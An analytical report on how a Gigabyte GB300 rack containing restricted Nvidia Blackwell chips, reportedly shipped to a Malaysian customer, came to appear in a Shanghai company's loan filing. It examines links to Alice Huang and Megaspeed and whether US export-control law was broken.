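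Gigabyte changed course late on Sunday 29 November, when it issued a notice to investors through the Taiwan stock exchange. Its spokesperson, Vincent Liu, took questions at a press conference the next morning.

### Gigabyte's account

According to the notice, as summarised by 黃 (2026) in *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清*, the serial number belongs to a sample machine that Gigabyte shipped to a customer in Malaysia at the end of 2025, after obtaining an export licence. At the press conference, the company said that the machine did not belong in Shanghai and that it could not explain how the machine might have arrived there. The headline of DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) quotes Gigabyte as saying that it is also a victim.

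黃's article reconciles Reuters's report that Gigabyte had traced the machine with Agence France-Presse's more cautious account. Gigabyte had matched the serial number to a shipment in its own records, but could not yet confirm that the rack had ever been in Shanghai. It was still comparing those records with customs papers and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack was.

A sample is normally a unit that a customer tests before placing a larger order. A GB300 rack costs several million dollars, so this shipment was more significant than the word suggests. It is unclear whether the customer bought the rack or borrowed it. If Gigabyte had lent it, the company should have noticed when it wasn't returned. A sale is more likely, since Gigabyte has not said that anyone stole it.

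Gigabyte also told reporters that it believed it had made further small shipments to the same customer after this one, according to AsiaOne. Its uncertainty is odd, since it had just searched its shipping records, and AsiaOne did not report what the shipments contained. They deserve as much attention as the rack. If the customer can show the later machines running in a Malaysian data centre, perhaps it lost control of only one unit. An innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe if those machines are missing too.

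Gigabyte requires buyers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers, and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. The company said it would immediately stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement, and 黃 adds that it would also hold the customer liable. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a seller cannot tell from a signed pledge where a rack goes after it ships.

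### Whose export licence?

Several outlets reported that Gigabyte had a licence, but all of them were repeating the company's own claim. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that Gigabyte has not published the licence, and found no comment on the matter from Nvidia or the US Commerce Department.

DIGITIMES describes the licence as permission from the American side. 黃 and 三立新聞網 mention a licence without saying which government issued it. These accounts may actually differ, because Taiwan has its own permit system for exports of strategic high-tech goods. A Taiwanese exporter with only the Taiwanese permit could truthfully say it had obtained an export licence.

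The licence may not have been American, because under the rules published in late 2025, sellers generally did not need US permission to send Blackwell hardware to Malaysia. The main exception was for buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another restricted country. If Gigabyte did get a US licence for this rack, it may have applied out of caution, or the customer may have had a foreign parent that triggered the requirement.

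A US licence application lists the buyer and the intended end user, and a Taiwanese one also lists the buyer. If Gigabyte's account is accurate, at least one government already has the name that Gigabyte is withholding.

### The Malaysian customer

None of the reports from 30 November and 1 December names the customer. According to Voltgrid News, Liu said that the customer accounts for a small share of Gigabyte's revenue and that Southeast Asia as a whole takes about 20 per cent of the company's shipments. This does little to narrow down who the customer is, since a buyer could spend tens of millions of dollars a year and still be a small customer for a large server assembler.

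The customer may have belonged to Megaspeed, which has Malaysian subsidiaries. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, but shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including Giga Computing, Gigabyte's server unit.

Gigabyte, however, promised to halt shipments only if it found a breach. A week earlier, the United States had put Megaspeed and several related companies, including the Malaysian subsidiaries, on the Entity List, so Gigabyte could already no longer supply them freely. The conditional promise is therefore slight evidence that the customer was not one of the listed companies. It was probably another company, though it could have been a reseller that supplied one of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Voltgrid News reports that Bloomberg said it had no evidence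 that Megaspeed had shipped Nvidia equipment to the Shanghai site.

The known facts fit a reseller fairly well, but no public evidence shows whether the buyer was a reseller or a small cloud company. Resellers normally order samples, buy in small quantities and pass machines on. Small cloud companies that never intend to resell anything also order samples and buy in small quantities.

Liu said on 30 November that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors and investigators had contacted Gigabyte. This was the first working day after Bloomberg's story, so the lack of contact does not mean much. *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays an Agence France-Presse report from two weeks earlier that Malaysia was investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary over possible diversion of AI chips. That investigation began before the rack came to light,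 and no report connects the two. Before Bloomberg's story, Nvidia had also reportedly ordered its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries (Liew, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia and 3 other SEA*).

### Between Malaysia and Shanghai

The public record of the rack's journey starts with Gigabyte's shipment in late 2025 and ends with the Shanghai bank's filing in November 2026, with nothing in between.

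The rack could have reached Shanghai by many routes after the sale. The customer could have sent it straight to China, or sold it to a middleman who did. It could have passed through Hong Kong or a third country. A freight company might have collected it at the airport in Malaysia and put it on another plane, or it could have run in a Malaysian data centre for months before someone sold it.

The last possibility deserves more attention than it has had, because Shenzhen asking prices for Blackwell Ultra servers more than doubled between April and October 2026. By the autumn, Chinese buyers might have paid several times the roughly $4 million that an owner had spent on a rack in good faith. The diversion could therefore have been planned from the start or prompted later by the higher prices, and Gigabyte's checks on the customer in 2025 could have caught it only if it was already planned.

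Ordinary business and government records could fill most of the gap.

| Record | Who should have it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese export declaration and freight documents | Gigabyte, the freight company, Taiwanese customs | Where the rack went and who signed for it |
| Malaysian import declaration | The importer, Malaysian customs | Whether the rack formally entered Malaysia |
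| Malaysian export declaration and permit | The exporter, Malaysian authorities | When it left, and for what stated destination |
| Import declaration in Hong Kong or mainland China | The importer, local customs | Who brought it in, and under what description |
| The Malaysian customer's books | The customer | Whether it sold the rack, to whom and for how much |
| The invoice behind the loan | Shanghai Shuoyao and possibly its bank | Who made the last sale |
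| Component, repair and software records | Nvidia and Gigabyte | Which parts the rack contained, and possibly where it ran |

The Malaysian export permit could be especially informative, because since July 2025 Malaysia has required one for exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. If the rack left lawfully after that, an application should name the applicant. A missing application would mean that someone either ignored the rule or described the cargo as something else.

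A smuggler can describe an AI machine as a "used server" on a customs declaration, and the international tariff code for computers also covers cheap office servers. The weight is harder to falsify because carriers weigh what they load. An investigator might get further by looking for a crate of roughly the right weight, sent in the right months, than by searching for the word "Nvidia".

The customer's books would probably provide the quickest answer. Gigabyte has already asked the customer for proof, and Malaysian authorities could demand it. The invoice in Shanghai would be just as useful, because someone could use it to trace the rack back from Shuoyao's supplier, but a Chinese bank has little reason to give it to an American investigator.

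Nvidia's own data could help, since the company makes the chips and may have later contact with a machine through repairs and software. But its records on Megaspeed suggest that the data may not be complete. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors from 2023 to late 2025 according to customs data, while Nvidia's records list roughly 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is more than a third of the customs figure, but it doesn't prove that this many went missing, because customs data can count a chip twice if it crosses a border twice. Nvidia said its checks had found no sign of diversion. Still, if the company can't reconcile its count for its largest customer in Southeast Asia, it may know little about one sample rack sold by another company.

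### "Too big to smuggle"

In May 2025, before the Shanghai find, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and that nobody would be putting one in a pocket or a backpack. The GB300 NVL72, from the same family, weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, so he was roughly right about the weight.

The rack's size and weight do not rule out smuggling, because it can travel as ordinary freight. It weighs about as much as a family car, and criminals regularly ship stolen cars between continents in ordinary containers. A standard 20-foot container can carry more than 20 tonnes, and the rack takes up less than a square metre of floor. At about 2 m tall, it will not fit upright in the hold of a passenger plane, but a cargo plane, a ship or a lorry can take it. Smugglers could also remove the 18 trays that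 hold the chips and send them separately, although the buyer would still need a suitable cabinet with its cabling and power equipment.

Legitimate racks are routinely shipped this way, and moving this one from Malaysia to Shanghai would have been no harder physically than getting it to Malaysia. The difficulty lies in the paperwork, and a large crate is about as easy to describe falsely as a small one. The cost of freight would not have deterred anyone either. At October's asking prices in Shenzhen, the chips in one rack could have sold for well over $10 million more than the rack cost abroad, which would cover chartering a cargo plane.

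A rack this size is harder to hide once it has arrived, because its weight, power and cooling needs limit the buildings an inspector would have to visit. Voltgrid News adds that a machine this heavy leaves a trail of serial numbers, warranty records and bank filings. Here, that trail became public because Shuoyao borrowed money and its bank recorded the serial number. If Shuoyao had paid cash and never used the rack as collateral, Bloomberg would have had no filing to find.

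If the rack is in Malaysia after all, and only its number was copied into a Chinese loan document, we can learn nothing from this case about smuggling large machines. The argument from weight would still be weak. Huang would have done better to claim that large systems are easy to trace if somebody checks on them.

### Two other traces

Bloomberg had used a similar method earlier in November, though its findings left a different gap. It reported that Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company and Nvidia partner, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked the equipment to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. EconoTimes also relays an Agence France-Presse report that Alice Huang founded Longteng.

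In that case, the early buyer is publicly known to be Aperia because a person familiar with the purchase told Bloomberg. Gigabyte, the manufacturer, gave the equivalent information about the GB300 rack but didn't name the buyer. Outsiders can't check what the anonymous source said, whereas Gigabyte's account is on the record and the company could one day have to prove it.

Neither trace shows how the machines travelled. Bloomberg said it was unclear how Longteng had obtained the Dell servers or whether Alice Huang had been involved, so the Aperia purchase is not evidence that Aperia sent anything to China. The case is also weaker than the Blackwell one because Nvidia could lawfully sell the servers' H800 chips in China until late 2023. Without a date for the transfer, it is hard to say whether the servers' presence in Shanghai was a problem.

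C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, started with the part of the journey that Bloomberg could not trace. It used Southeast Asian trade data and other records to identify 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia graphics processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

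That comes to about $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one eight-chip Hopper server. The 50 shipments together were worth slightly less than the $14 million Shuoyao borrowed. The typical shipment in the C4ADS data was therefore a crate or two of older hardware, and a single GB300 rack would have stood out if it had been declared honestly.

The main limit of the method is that it depends on shippers describing their goods honestly. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Trade data can show that goods crossed a border and what the shipper called them, but they miss falsely described goods, so they probably catch careless exporters more often than careful ones. They also usually don't trace goods past the importer, which may be a Hong Kong trading company with no data centre of its own.

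C4ADS found restricted chips moving to China through Malaysia, which makes the Malaysian route more plausible. Its shipment data cannot show that this rack went that way, because they end in 2025 and a rack that reached Malaysia at the very end of that year may not have left until 2026.

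## What connects the data centre to Alice Huang and Megaspeed

Alice Huang is connected to the Yangtze River Delta Project mainly through Kang Wei, the site's president, whom several newspapers describe as her husband. She is also connected to it through companies in which he and her sister, Huang Yu, had interests. Her connection to the GB300 rack is much weaker.

| Link | Reported by | Date of report | Kind of evidence |
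|---|---|---|---|
| Kang Wei is president of the data centre | Bloomberg | 27 November 2026 | News report of a company post |
| Kang Wei is Alice Huang's partner | Bloomberg | 27 November 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| An investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang Wei once held shares in Century Longteng, part of the developer's group | Reuters | 25 November 2026 | Corporate records |
| Alice Huang was once a director of a company in which the developer owns 70 per cent | Reuters | 25 November 2026 | Corporate records |
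| Alice Huang controls the Tokyo parent of Shanghai Kezhan | Caixin, a Chinese business magazine | November 2026 or earlier | Other press |
| Shanghai Shuoyao does business with Megaspeed | Shuoyao itself | 27 November 2026 | Company statement |
| Megaspeed told investors in 2024 about a very large computing cluster in an unnamed area | Bloomberg | December 2025 | Company document |

### Alice Huang and Kang Wei

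Alice Huang's Chinese name is Huang Le. According to *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a profile in a newsletter on Chinese technology, she began her career at Hexi Investment, a private investment firm in Shanghai. She may have been a reporter before that. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) mentions a former reporter for Chinese state media who held executive roles at Megaspeed, probably Huang.

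Kang founded Hexi in 2010 after a career in Chinese finance, in which he came second in a national ranking of investment strategists in 2004 and was running a mutual fund company at 33. Hexi started with share trading, moved on to takeovers of listed companies and gaming businesses, and later went into data centres and computing outside China.

News outlets describe the couple's relationship differently. Reuters calls Kang her husband, as does Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang’s Husband Built a Data-Center Empire Backed by the Chinese State* (2026), a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. The New York Times wrote on 2 December that he "appears to be" her husband. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter who said he was introduced as her romantic partner. A partner in charge of the site would connect her to it whether or not they are legally married.

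The Journal put the proposed investments linked to Kang's enterprises between 2021 and 2024 at more than $9 billion, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* (2026). The word "Built" in NDTV's headline is an overstatement, because companies and local governments in China later shrink or drop many of the projects they announce.

Kang also has a history with regulators. In 2014 and 2015 Hexi raised more than 1.8 billion yuan and traded shares in the listed company Huizhou Technology through several accounts. China's securities regulator later found that the accounts together held more than 5 per cent of the company for four months without the legally required disclosures. The newsletter says regulators also held Kang responsible in later disclosure cases. *Fraudes, processos e data centers* (Wee, Mozur and Wu, 2026), a Portuguese version of a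 New York Times profile, describes Kang as a skilled financier who repeatedly tested the limits of Chinese securities law and built ties with officials. Reuters could not reach Kang, Huang Yu or Alice Huang for comment.

The securities cases had nothing to do with Nvidia chips, but they are a reason for caution about shareholder lists. Kang's firm had once built up a large stake that outsiders could not see by looking at any single account. The absence of Alice Huang's relatives from a company's registered owners is therefore only modest evidence that the family had no influence over it.

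### Megaspeed's rise and its owners

Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of another business, although news reports usually say that Alice Huang founded it in 2023. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the Chinese gaming company 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that Huang controlled. In November 2023, Huang Le sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company whose owner, Tan Yong Pong, is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

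Bloomberg, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, says Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation. The two accounts probably describe the same approval, with the four days counted from the change of owner. Nvidia was quick in either case, but a company that had existed for some months is a slightly less odd partner than one less than a week old.

On paper, Alice Huang had already sold Megaspeed when Nvidia approved it, but she stayed in the business. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, describes her standing next to Jensen Huang at a bar in Taipei in June 2024, seven months after the sale, as an executive of a company about to spend billions on Nvidia's products. So neither the sale nor Megaspeed's statement that she left in August 2025 is a good guide to how much influence she had. She may have given up all influence that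 month, much earlier, or not at all.

It is also unclear who ultimately owned or controlled Tan's company. In late 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. C4ADS reported in September 2026 that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. Both statements can be true, because a shareholder is whoever appears on the register, while a beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls the company or profits from it. Senator Cotton's letter goes further and calls 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Even if that is right, 7Road had sold Megaspeed before the large purchases began.

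Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. The imports were worth about 800 times its cash, not the many thousands of times that Thairath Online reports. The company has not explained where the money came from. A cloud company can pay for hardware with loans or with advances from a big customer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, name the Chinese technology group Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. They had been following Megaspeed's construction in Malaysia for some time, but could not get access to any of its cloud services to test them.

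More than half of the $4.6 billion went on Blackwell products, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. A buyer may take delivery before its building has power, so boxed chips are not suspicious in themselves, but they are easier to divert than running chips.

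So Megaspeed plausibly had access to Blackwell hardware in Malaysia, where Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025. A delivery there at that time neither rules Megaspeed out nor points to it. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed stopped buying Nvidia hardware by the middle of 2025 and gave up plans for another $3.2 billion of it, after which Alice Huang left. But Bloomberg's customs data show a further batch of Blackwell products arriving that November, which the company had perhaps ordered earlier. Many other companies in Malaysia were also buying the same machines.

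In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders in a memo that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company at its Malaysian site, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Bridge gave no reason in the memo. By then US officials were investigating who owned Megaspeed and whether it had smuggled chips to China.

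Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all the rules that apply to it, including US export controls. At one point, Singapore's police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel. By December 2025 she was out of custody and helping the investigation. A year later The Straits Times described her whereabouts as unknown.

### Who developed and ran the site

The Yangtze River Delta Project is a $6.3 billion complex, and its developer is Century Huatong, a Chinese gaming company. The ownership chain in AsiaOne's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, looks like this:

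- Century Huatong developed the site. Tencent holds about 10 per cent of Century Huatong's shares.
  - Shanghai Century Longteng now belongs entirely to Century Huatong. Earlier shareholders included a Shanghai state-backed fund and an investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang Wei.
    - Century Litong, which rents out servers at the site, started in 2023 as a subsidiary of Century Longteng. Lettall Electronic invested in it that year and had taken full ownership by mid-2024.

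The family's known shareholding was therefore a past one, in a company in the middle of the ownership chain. Century Litong has left the group. Reuters counts it among the companies linked to Alice Huang because it used to belong to the group, but most of its activity after mid-2024 took place under an owner with no reported family tie to her.

Kang's management posts are better evidence than the shares. A 2022 government announcement identified him as executive director of Century Longteng. He chaired Wuhu Century Longteng, a data-centre company in Anhui province, until 2024. Bloomberg described him as president of the Shanghai site. These reports come from different newsrooms and at least one rests on an official document, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about his importance in the business.

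Another record shows that Alice Huang used to be a director of a company in which Century Huatong owns 70 per cent. This is a firmer link than a family relationship because a directorship carries legal duties, but it connects her to the developer's group, not to the data centre. *Alice Huang's Rise* also places both Century Huatong and 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, among the companies in Hexi's deals, often with the same investors. If this is right, the site's developer and 7Road shared financial backers well before anyone shipped a GB300.

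Shanghai Century Longteng, Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing are easy to confuse, but the reporting names them separately. Chinese filings connected the last of these to the Dell servers. The shared word "Longteng" suggests a common origin, but only shareholder records could show that the same people controlled all three.

Neither Shuoyao, which pledged the GB300 rack, nor Kezhan, which described the GB200 server, appears in the chain. This is not especially strange, because a large data centre works rather like an office block, in which the landlord provides the floor, electricity, cooling and guards, and the tenants bring their own computers. The landlord may own no servers, and a tenant can borrow against its machines with little involvement from the landlord.

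Kang's position as president of the site doesn't by itself show how much he knew about the rack. His engineers would have noticed it, because somebody had to connect its power and cooling, but they wouldn't have needed to see an invoice or a customs form. The rack was worth roughly $4 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of what the complex cost. Kang could easily have run the site without hearing about it, though he could also have known everything.

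Tencent's part in the site is smaller than early announcements suggested. In 2020, the company and the Songjiang district government announced a partnership to develop the centre. A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company never owned or operated the complex, that its name and trademarks had appeared there without its permission, and that it invested in Century Huatong for the games. Tencent also denies that it ever had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. The spokesperson said Tencent uses outside hosting companies, and it could have rented space in the complex without owning or operating it. Reuters found no evidence that Tencent bought, rented or ran the servers listed in the records Reuters has.

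Century Huatong, Century Litong, Lettall and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters.

### The two borrowers

Kezhan is the most direct link between Alice Huang and a Blackwell machine. The Business Times reports that a parent company in Tokyo controls Kezhan. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's article, cites Caixin as reporting that Alice Huang controls the parent. If Caixin is right, she controlled, through the parent, a company that told its lender it had a GB200 server in Shanghai. That would be much worse for her than having a partner who ran the building.

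However, the claim depends on one magazine, and outsiders would struggle to check it because Japan's public company register lists a private company's directors but not its shareholders. Her control of the parent would also matter much more if she held it in late 2025, when Kezhan obtained its loan. The machine in question is the GB200 server, which outsiders know only from the borrower's description. Caixin's report doesn't connect her to the GB300 rack with the Gigabyte serial number.

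The rack belonged to Shuoyao. In a reply quoted by Stan, the company described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Shuoyao presumably meant to play down the relationship, but it also confirmed that one existed. The phrase could cover almost anything one computing company sells to another, including software, maintenance, rented capacity and hardware. Shuoyao could clarify much of this by publishing its contracts with Megaspeed and the invoice for the rack. An invoice from an unrelated dealer would support its description of the cooperation as ordinary.

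There may be a second link. Chinese commentary alleges that Shuoyao, the rack's owner, sold overpriced software to Kezhan, which Alice Huang controls, according to Caixin. Both reports are unconfirmed, and even if they are accurate, buying software from Shuoyao would not make Kezhan the owner of the rack.

### The investor presentation

In 2024 Megaspeed sent investors a slide deck in Mandarin that referred to the largest cluster of an Nvidia cloud partner, already built "in a specific area". While trying to find out where that was, Bloomberg's reporters found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near the Shanghai site, for work on restricted Nvidia chips.

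If the "specific area" was Songjiang, Megaspeed was presenting the Yangtze River Delta Project to investors as its largest data centre, or at least as a project it could take credit for. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with no operations in China. The vague wording is also suspicious, because a company that has built the biggest cluster of its kind would normally want investors to know which city it is in, unless naming the city could cause trouble.

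But the slide does not name Shanghai, and the identification relies on the job advertisements and the shared branding. The sentence is also ambiguous about whose cluster it was. Reuters describes Century Litong, which rented out servers at the Shanghai site, as itself an Nvidia preferred cloud partner. Start-ups often exaggerate to investors, and Megaspeed might have been taking credit for machines that belonged to Century Litong, a company in the same circle.

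The deck is older than the first GB300 racks, so it could show that Megaspeed had an interest in the site, but not that the company later sent this machine there.

### Running the site, supplying the rack and arranging the deal

The strength of the evidence varies widely across three claims that coverage of the find has tended to treat as one: that people close to Alice Huang ran or owned the site, that Megaspeed supplied the rack, and that Huang arranged for it to go there.

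Good evidence supports the claim that someone close to Alice Huang ran the site. Bloomberg names Kang as its president, and Reuters and The New York Times place him in senior posts at related companies. The evidence for an ownership link is weaker. An investment company linked to Kang and Huang Yu used to hold shares in a subsidiary of the developer, but that is far from owning the data centre, and Century Huatong has since taken over the whole subsidiary.

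No public evidence shows that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Bloomberg, which has covered the company for longer than most newsrooms, said it had no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site. The suspicion is still reasonable, because Megaspeed bought Blackwell machines in quantity, operated in Malaysia, did business with Shuoyao and could not show Nvidia's inspectors all its chips in use. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a significant risk that the company was involved in diversion. That risk justifies refusing to sell Megaspeed more chips, but it doesn't show who sold this rack. The name of Gigabyte's Malaysian customer would do more to identify the seller than all of this evidence combined.

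Jensen Huang told Congress on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). The qualification matters because Nvidia's knowledge came from site visits and its own records, and its count of Megaspeed's chips was about 50,000 lower than the customs figure. He also had strong personal and commercial reasons to hope it was true. His statement is fair evidence that Nvidia had not caught Megaspeed diverting chips, but weak evidence that no diversion happened.

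The claim that Alice Huang arranged the deal has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has published an order, payment, message or similar record connecting her with the rack's purchase or shipment. Megaspeed says she left the company some months before Gigabyte shipped the machine. She could still have acted through Kang, or through the Tokyo company if she controls it, but that possibility is not evidence that she did.

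The allegation that Alice Huang spied for China is about information, so even if it is entirely true, it is not evidence of who bought this rack, who shipped it or how it got to Shanghai. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had determined that she gave information to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Stanciuc says only that US officials suspect her of spying. China has denied the allegations, which Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang's Husband Built A State-Backed Data-Centre Network In China* (2026) describes as unproven. Jensen Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, a warning officials can give to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

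## Whether the rack's presence in Shanghai broke US law

If the rack is in Shanghai, somebody almost certainly broke US export law by sending it there. The public evidence does not show who did, and the culprit may be a company that no news report has named.

Under the Commerce Department's general prohibitions, copied in LegalFix's *§ 736.2*, whether the rack's presence in Shanghai broke US law depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use, and on the conduct of the people involved.

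### Was the rack a controlled item?

Under the Commerce Department's export controls, category 3A090 covers advanced chips and category 4A090 covers computers that contain them. In October 2023, the department rewrote 3A090 with simpler paragraphs .a and .b, and added ".z" paragraphs to nine other categories (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The .z paragraphs cover machines that belong in another category, for example because of their encryption features, but contain chips as powerful as those in 3A090.

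Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips. The main test is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under paragraph .a. The original Blackwell chip reaches 2,250 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a score of at least 36,000, and Blackwell Ultra is no slower. The GB300 NVL72 therefore clearly belongs in 4A090.a or one of the matching .z paragraphs, and the licence requirement is the same either way.

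That requirement is in *§ 742.6 Regional stability* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In the version in force in June 2026, a company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer these items "to or within any destination worldwide". The Commerce Department did not enforce all of this, but it never stopped enforcing the requirement for China.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or software. The rule clearly covers a Blackwell rack, even one that a Taiwanese company built around chips from a Taiwanese factory, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and chip factories depend on American tools. Gigabyte has not argued otherwise, but says in its defence that it had a licence.

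### Was there a licence, and for what?

An export licence covers a particular transaction and specifies the item, buyer, destination and usually the end user and purpose. Permission to send a rack to a Malaysian company for testing therefore does not allow that company to send it on to Shanghai. The re-export needs its own licence, and no one has reported one. Such a licence is very unlikely to exist, since the United States does not authorise Blackwell chips for China. The Commerce Department could check its records to confirm whether it issued one.

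The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains the rules that applied to the first leg of the journey in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the extension, though the text stayed in the regulations. When Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025, the regulations therefore still required a licence for Malaysia, but BIS was not enforcing that requirement.

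BIS kept one part of the requirement in force. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these products to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is located. Exporters had asked whether this still applied, and BIS issued the guidance in May 2026 to confirm that it did. The guidance also pointed readers to the rules on voluntary self-disclosure, which suggests BIS thought some sellers had already got this wrong.

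The most important unknown about the Malaysian sale is who ultimately owned the customer. Gigabyte could have shipped the rack to a Malaysian-owned customer without a US licence and with little legal risk. But if the customer had a Chinese parent, the sale needed a US licence, and a Taiwanese export permit would not have been a substitute. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since made licences for Malaysia compulsory again for most buyers, but only from 19 November 2026.

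Timing also matters for Kezhan's 32 H200 servers. Kezhan obtained its financing in late 2025, close to Trump's decision that December to allow H200 sales to China. If the servers were already in Shanghai by then, they probably arrived without a licence, and the later change of policy would not make their export lawful. The leasing firm could instead have financed machines still on order, but a seller would have had little time to obtain a licence and deliver them.

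### How US rules reach foreign companies

Once someone has exported an item unlawfully, US law also restricts what other people may do with it. Section 764.2(e) of BIS's regulations bars anyone from buying, storing, using, selling, transporting or financing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Its wording closely follows the statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*. Nationality is no defence, since BIS says in a section on goods sent to Libya that the same rule applies to "a non-U.S. Third Party".

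Knowledge is hard to establish. Under the regulations, a person who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and an investigator can infer that awareness from the person's deliberate effort not to find out. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest a product is going somewhere it shouldn't. Examples include a customer whose business has no use for the product and a freight company listed as the final destination. A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping.

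The company that sends the machine to China faces greater legal risk. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export or re-export without proving that the sender knew about the rule. The maximum is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for a $4 million rack it would be around $8 million. A criminal conviction requires proof that the person acted wilfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

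### What investigators would have to show

Nvidia supplied the chips, but Gigabyte sold the rack. A case against Nvidia would need evidence that someone there knew, or had strong reason to believe, that this machine or its parts were going to China. No such evidence has become public, and Nvidia's management is unlikely to have tracked a single sample rack. Both companies now have to be careful. Bloomberg has reported where the rack appears to be, so an engineer who repaired it could be servicing an item with knowledge of a violation.

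Gigabyte's legal position depends on its paperwork and on the customer's parent company. Investigators would compare what Gigabyte told the licensing authority with what its sales staff knew, and would review its red-flag checks. The further small shipments to the same customer could count against Gigabyte if warning signs had appeared by then. If the customer was what it claimed to be but lied about its plans, Gigabyte probably broke no US law.

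The Malaysian buyer is the most obvious suspect, though another party may have exported the rack unlawfully. If the buyer sent the rack to China, it re-exported a controlled item without a licence, and its written promise to Gigabyte not to divert the machine would be good evidence that it knew about the restriction. If it sold the rack to another Malaysian company without knowing that company would send it to China, the second company made the unlawful export. A thief could also have taken the rack, though Gigabyte has not suggested this.

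A middleman who arranged the sale to a Chinese buyer would have difficulty claiming ignorance, because his job was to find out where the goods were going. A freight company could claim it more easily, since its staff may have seen only a heavy crate and a false description. Prosecutors would need to show that the staff knew what was inside or deliberately avoided finding out.

Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack as its own, so it presumably bought, stored or used it. A computing company would struggle to claim that it had never heard of the American restrictions on Blackwell, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it knew this rack had come without permission. The company could say that it bought the rack from a Chinese dealer who told it the paperwork was in order. That defence would be weak, because no Blackwell licence for China is known to exist, but a criminal court would have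 to consider it.

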